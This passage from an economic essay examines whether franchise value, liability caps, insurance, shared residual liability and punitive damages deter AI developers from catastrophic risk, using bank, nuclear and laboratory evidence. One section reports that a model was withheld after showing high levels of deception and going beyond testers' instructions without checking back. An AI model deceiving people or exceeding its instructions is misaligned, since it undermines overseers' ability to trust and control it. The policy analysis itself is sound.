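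One plausible reason is that a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers, whereas an independent owner lost electricity sales whenever its reactor was shut, and so had more reason to avoid safety problems that could close it. Hausman's study therefore comes closer than the other studies of physical risk to testing how firms behave when an accident would put more of their profits at risk. But the new owners also brought in new managers, often from companies that ran many reactors, and their experience may have mattered as much as their incentives.

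The incentive improved safety because faults that endanger the public often also stop a reactor from producing electricity. An AI model, however, can be reliable and profitable and still be able to help a criminal build a weapon. The developer's wish to keep selling it would then reduce breakdowns but not necessarily the chance of a catastrophe.

### A laboratory experiment

Researchers rarely see how much a company spends on safety, so for *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (2013), Angelova, Armantier and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in Jena, Germany, in which students chose whether to pay for it. Students first earned 40 units of money by doing sums. In each of five rounds, a student then faced a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out everything another student owned, and could pay one unit to cut the chance to 1 per cent. They then repeated all five rounds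 with new partners.

In half of the sessions the victim had 30 units, which the person responsible could always repay. In the other half the victim had 50, which they could never repay in full. The table shows how often the students paid for safety.

| Rule | Victim had 30 units | Victim had 50 units |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | 47% | 53% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |

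Under both liability rules, the differences between the columns were small enough to be due to chance. The theory also predicted no difference, so the results do not show that people generally take the same care whether or not they can pay for the harm. Under strict liability, spending one unit on safety saved an expected 1.2 units for a student who could pay in full and at least 1.4 units for a student who would lose everything, so it was worthwhile in both cases. To test whether having little to lose makes people careless, the experimenters would have had to give students less than 25 units, so that safety cost more than it saved.

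The experiment varied the size of the harm while keeping present assets about the same. It did not vary future profits, because an accident cost the person responsible only money already earned. A more direct test would give some students a valuable series of later rounds, cancel those rounds if they caused an accident, and see whether they spent more on safety than the others.

Most surprisingly, students paid for safety about half the time even when they owed the victim nothing. Those who rated themselves as more selfish did so less often. Conscience may therefore lead people to take some care that the economic model leaves out, though a student deciding alone about one stranger is under much less pressure than an executive with investors to satisfy.

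### From frequent losses to rare catastrophes

The bank studies test the hypothesis most directly, but banks' ordinary risks differ from an AI catastrophe in ways that affect deterrence. A bad loan automatically reduces the bank's own wealth, whereas a developer whose model harms strangers loses money only if a court, a regulator or its customers react. Some borrowers also default every year, so banks can learn which precautions would have helped.

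Researchers can also learn from this experience, whereas learning from rare disasters would be almost impossible. Suppose that a larger stake halves a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year. A sample of 938 yearly observations, the size used by Demsetz and colleagues, would on average contain about two catastrophes at the higher rate and one at the lower. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. With five developers, collecting that much data would take nearly 190 years.

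Researchers could study smaller incidents instead, as they do with nuclear plants, but a developer could become much better at avoiding everyday failures without becoming any better at preventing a catastrophe.

The losses of 2008 are a closer parallel for AI developers than ordinary bad loans. Many came from securities with high credit ratings, which paid steadily for years and then collapsed together. Until the collapse, a bank that held them could look profitable and safe. Franchise value could deter it from buying them only if the people in charge thought such a collapse was reasonably likely. Overconfidence could weaken the deterrent in the same way at an AI developer, however large its owners' stake.

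## When the same future profits reward haste

In the care model, a company makes a disaster less likely by spending money, and a given amount of testing or security costs the same whether the company is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. A larger stake therefore justifies more care. But sometimes the only way to make a model safer is to release it later, and a developer that waits may lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals. The more profit it expects, the more it stands to lose by waiting, so the same profits that are supposed to make it careful also give it a reason to hurry.

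### When waiting costs a share of the profits

Suppose delaying a release would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but cost the developer 2 per cent of its expected future profits. For simplicity, assume that franchise value is the owners' whole stake and that a catastrophe would destroy all of it. The table compares the delay with a $1 billion testing programme that would reduce the risk by the same amount without delaying the release. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

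| Franchise value | Gain from halving the risk | Cost of the testing programme | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

The larger company pays for the testing programme and the smaller one doesn't, as the franchise value hypothesis predicts. But neither company delays. Having ten times the franchise value multiplies both the gain from waiting and its cost by ten, so the choice stays the same. The owners will wait only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by more percentage points than the percentage of future profits it costs. When the risk is 1 per cent, they will refuse any delay that costs more than 1 per cent of future profits, even one that would remove the risk completely.

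Net assets strengthen the incentive to delay a little, because a catastrophe threatens them more than a delay does, and a delay leaves them mostly intact. With $250 billion of net assets and $1.5 trillion of franchise value, Anthropic would gain $8.75 billion from the same delay and lose $30 billion. A company's net assets would have to be more than three times its franchise value for the gain to exceed the loss.

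If the catastrophe would do $5 trillion of harm, the delay reduces expected harm to others by $25 billion. That is more than the $20 billion the delay costs the larger company, some of which rivals would earn instead.

The company's owners would release the model rather than delay it, with or without a liability cap. Damages cannot exceed what the company is worth, so the $5 billion in the table is already the most they can gain from a delay that halves the risk. With a $20 billion cap and λ at 0.3, they would lose $320 billion in a catastrophe, and the delay would be worth only $1.6 billion to them.

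The cap does matter for short delays. Without it, the owners would give up as much as 0.5 per cent of future profits to halve the risk, but with it they would give up only 0.16 per cent. At a 10 per cent return, this means they would accept a delay of up to 19 days in all the company's excess profits without the cap and six days with it, provided no customers leave in the meantime.

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and how much a company actually loses by waiting depends on its lead. A developer a year ahead of its rivals could wait a month and lose very little. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks the first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model might gain a disproportionate share of the market and easier access to capital. If customers switch easily, a developer that releases late can win them back and loses little by waiting. But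 that developer should not expect large profits for long, so it would have less franchise value to protect.

### Leaders and laggards

Trout argues that falling behind competitors threatens the survival of many AI start-ups more immediately than liability for a rare disaster. Such companies lose money quickly and depend on investors who expect fast growth. One that stalls may have to close, or sell itself to owners who will push harder. Wanting to survive can then make a company less careful, as in Evans and Gilpatric's model.

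Anthropic now has enough cash to survive a bad year, so the argument about survival fits smaller developers better. The argument about losing ground to rivals still applies to all developers, including Anthropic.

Competition does reward some kinds of safety. Trout's example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented claims as fact. Every developer works on this problem because the company that solves it will win customers. Safeguards that mainly protect people other than the developer's customers attract little business.

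Trout argues that developers neglect catastrophic risks, citing reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release. OpenAI also disbanded its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70 per cent said that safety research should have a higher priority. These are good reasons to think companies do too little, but they don't establish that competition is the cause, because managers who thought the risk was small would behave in much the same way.

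The incentive to hurry is strongest for a company that has little to lose. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion could skip its last month of testing. Doing so would add one percentage point to the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe, but it would also give the developer a 5 per cent chance of overtaking the leaders and winning business worth $200 billion. The owners would gain $10 billion on average, while the extra risk to their present stake would cost them about $100 million. Other people would bear about $50 billion of expected harm.

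Those owners would need roughly $1 trillion of their own at stake before the fear of losing it deterred them. The future profits they hope to win are the same ones that make up the leaders' franchise value. When investors bid up the price of the leading developers, those companies have more to protect, but laggards also have more to gain by gambling.

A leader that expects such gambles has less reason to wait. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who said he had dragged his feet on AI and humanoid robots before concluding that "it's happening whether I do it or not". If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's delay does much less to protect the public, and the company still loses profits by waiting.

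### Founders who see no danger

Technology founders are unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks, according to research that Trout cites. Venture capitalists encourage these traits because they count on a few enormous successes to pay for many failures.

In the care model, underestimating the danger can make an accident much more likely. Owners with $1.75 trillion at stake who judged the risk correctly would spend about $3.6 billion on care, leaving a 0.057 per cent chance of an accident. If they thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, they would act as if they had only $175 billion at stake, and the chance would be 0.57 per cent. If they thought it was a hundredth of its true size, they would spend nothing, and the chance would be 2 per cent. A founder who believed a disaster was impossible would spend nothing on preventing it, however much the company was worth.

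Competition may also favour the people who make these mistakes. In auctions, the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout argues that the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest is likewise probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Overconfidence can't explain everything, because some founders talk openly about the danger. According to Friedman, Dario Amodei puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent. That estimate covers the technology as a whole, and a founder can fear AI in general and still trust the company's own models. If Amodei thought a single release carried a 10 per cent risk, halving that risk would be worth about 5 per cent of Anthropic's future profits.

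### Two decisions to hold back

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also gone beyond what testers asked it to do without checking back for directions. No accident or court judgment forced OpenAI to hold the model back, so restraint is possible despite competition.

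OpenAI probably gave up little by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, though. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more GPT-6 models the week before. It therefore still had new models to sell, and according to Mowshowitz it released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The faults were also ones that customers would notice. Gangwar reports that the main improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be its ability to work without human help. A business that lets a model work alone on its accounts or code has good reason to avoid one that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. Self-interest is therefore enough to explain what OpenAI did. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that endangers strangers only, for example by helping someone design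 a pathogen very capably.

Anthropic has held back in a different way. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits" on using AI to improve AI. After training a new frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

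Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect of such waits using a forecasting group's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In this model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

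If each wait delayed all of Anthropic's excess profits by its full length, the shorter one would cost the company's owners about $14 billion and the longer one about $49 billion. For the waits to be justified by self-interest alone, the shorter one would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points and the longer one by about 2.8. The actual costs are probably lower, since Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it waits.

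Investors showed no sign of alarm. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value, far more than a two-week wait could plausibly add or remove. The shares had been swinging widely for other reasons, so one morning's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the wait.

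Amodei says that some recruits choose Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that once a few of them tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the same practices. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a developer that visibly delays could recover some of the 2 per cent of future profits the delay costs, or even increase its franchise value.

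In the essay, Amodei acknowledges that competition drives a race to the bottom as well as this "Race to the Top", and he calls for a law. Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. Caution about a new procedure may explain part of the gap, but the gap is also what one would expect from a company that will give up some of its lead for safety and would give up more if its rivals had to do the same.

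A common rule can get developers to wait when self-interest would not. For example, two developers, each worth $1 trillion, might face the delay described earlier. If one waits alone, it loses $20 billion of business to the other. If both wait, neither loses customers, and each loses only $3 billion because its sales come later.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Gains 2 | Loses 15 |
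| Company releases | Gains 20 | No change |

Amounts are in billions of dollars, relative to both companies releasing. A company that waits gains $5 billion from halving its own risk. Whatever the rival does, the company does better by releasing, so both release and give up the $2 billion that each would have gained if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies that term to the real companies. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

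Antitrust law may prevent the developers from making that bargain themselves. Lawfare explains that a detailed agreement between competitors about when to release products could be illegal, and courts condemn some agreements to restrict output without considering whether their purpose was good. A law requiring the wait would avoid this problem but would not bind foreign rivals. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone.

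Politics is another obstacle. According to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

### Charging for risk in advance

Insurance could change developers' financial incentives without anyone having to choose the right length of delay. Founders would have to pay the premium before any accident, even if they think disaster is impossible.

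In the original example, a premium that reflected the full $5 trillion of possible harm would be $50 billion at a 1 per cent risk and $25 billion at 0.5 per cent. The delay would save the company $25 billion in premiums and cost it $20 billion, so it would wait. But a policy covering $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could provide, would cost $200 million before the delay and $100 million after it. The company would not give up $20 billion to save $100 million, so it would not wait.

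Even that small saving gives a rich company little new incentive. Trout points out that a fair premium alone leaves a company in a race with the same trade-off as before. It replaces damages the company already expected to pay with a regular bill of the same average size. Premiums add to deterrence only where they cover harm the company could not have paid for itself. For a developer worth $1 trillion, such harm starts far above the most coverage insurers can offer.

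A government could charge for the rest. Trout has suggested that it act as insurer of last resort for disasters that no private company can cover, and collect premiums based on risk. The premiums would in effect tax dangerous activity, and could pay for safety research. But the government would have to estimate the risk well. If it thought that the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe only to 0.7 per cent, delaying would cut the charge by only $15 billion, and the company would release the model immediately.

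The compulsory insurance that Trout recommends is much smaller, and it works mostly through the insurer's other powers. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy it, with cover of perhaps $2 billion or more for named catastrophic risks. They could not use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million, a small expense for a leading developer. But Trout expects insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of cover. The government could then press developers to form a mutual insurer like the nuclear operators', and threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint insurer if the developers did not.

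Either insurer would probably be the only one in the market, and a developer could not operate without its approval. It could therefore require every developer to finish the same tests before a release, so none would fall behind by complying. Because it would cover all the competitors, it would also have no reason to care which of them wins.

The weak point of a monopoly insurer is that it might not set a demanding standard. Trout warns that under negligence law it may prefer to keep industry standards low, because a company that meets them usually escapes liability. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

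### Making rivals pay

Friedman would instead make the other developers pay the damages that a ruined company cannot. Under this shared residual liability, each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, as measured by a formula that might include computing power and AI revenue. The proposal is modeled on state funds that pay an insolvent insurer's claims by charging the surviving insurers.

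Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and one could cause $5 trillion of harm. If it did, it would pay $1 trillion and the other four would owe the remaining $4 trillion. If the company delays, its rivals' expected bill falls by $20 billion. The company still loses $15 billion by waiting, so the rivals could compensate it in full and come out $5 billion ahead. They could also refuse to share computing or research with a company that would not wait, or offer it their own safety tools free.

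Friedman's rule also covers laggards. A developer worth $10 billion has little to lose if it is ruined, but its rivals would owe nearly all of the $5 trillion. Those rivals might also see the developer's dangers more clearly than its overconfident founder does.

Companies might be less careful if others pay for their mistakes. Friedman's main answer to this objection is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had exhausted its own money, so its owners would lose as much as before. If it would be better to keep that company in business, perhaps because it is best placed to limit further harm, the rivals' payments could be loans that it has to repay.

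It is less certain that the rivals would act in time. They would need to inspect each other's testing, and Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for their safety agreements. Trout doubts that charging companies after a disaster is enough, given how long nuclear operators took to start policing each other. A $5 trillion disaster would also bankrupt all five companies in the example, and governments might hesitate to enforce a rule that destroyed the whole industry.

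### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been far worse, courts should also make the company pay punitive damages for the risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

In the example, the harm exceeds what the company could pay by $4 trillion, which at a 1 per cent risk is $40 billion of expected harm. If a near miss has a 20 per cent chance, punitive damages of $200 billion for each one would make the company bear that $40 billion on average. A company worth $1 trillion could pay such a sum. If the delay also halved the chance of a near miss, it would save the owners $20 billion in expected punitive damages, on top of the $5 billion they already gained from a lower risk of ruin. The total of $25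 billion would exceed the $20 billion cost of waiting, so they would accept the delay.

The calculation depends on near misses and catastrophes having the same causes, so that preventing one prevents the other. A court would also have to estimate how close the accident came to disaster. American law also limits these awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a near miss that did $1 billion of harm might cost the company less than $10 billion in punitive damages.

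A laggard worth $10 billion could not pay $200 billion either, so Weil's rule would need to be backed by insurance for such companies. Trout notes that Weil would prefer the insurer to pay only after the company has used up its own assets, which would keep the owners' money at risk.

A liability cap that covered punitive damages would defeat the proposal. If a company could owe at most $20 billion for a near miss, halving the chance of one would save it only $2 billion in expected damages, so it would release the model.
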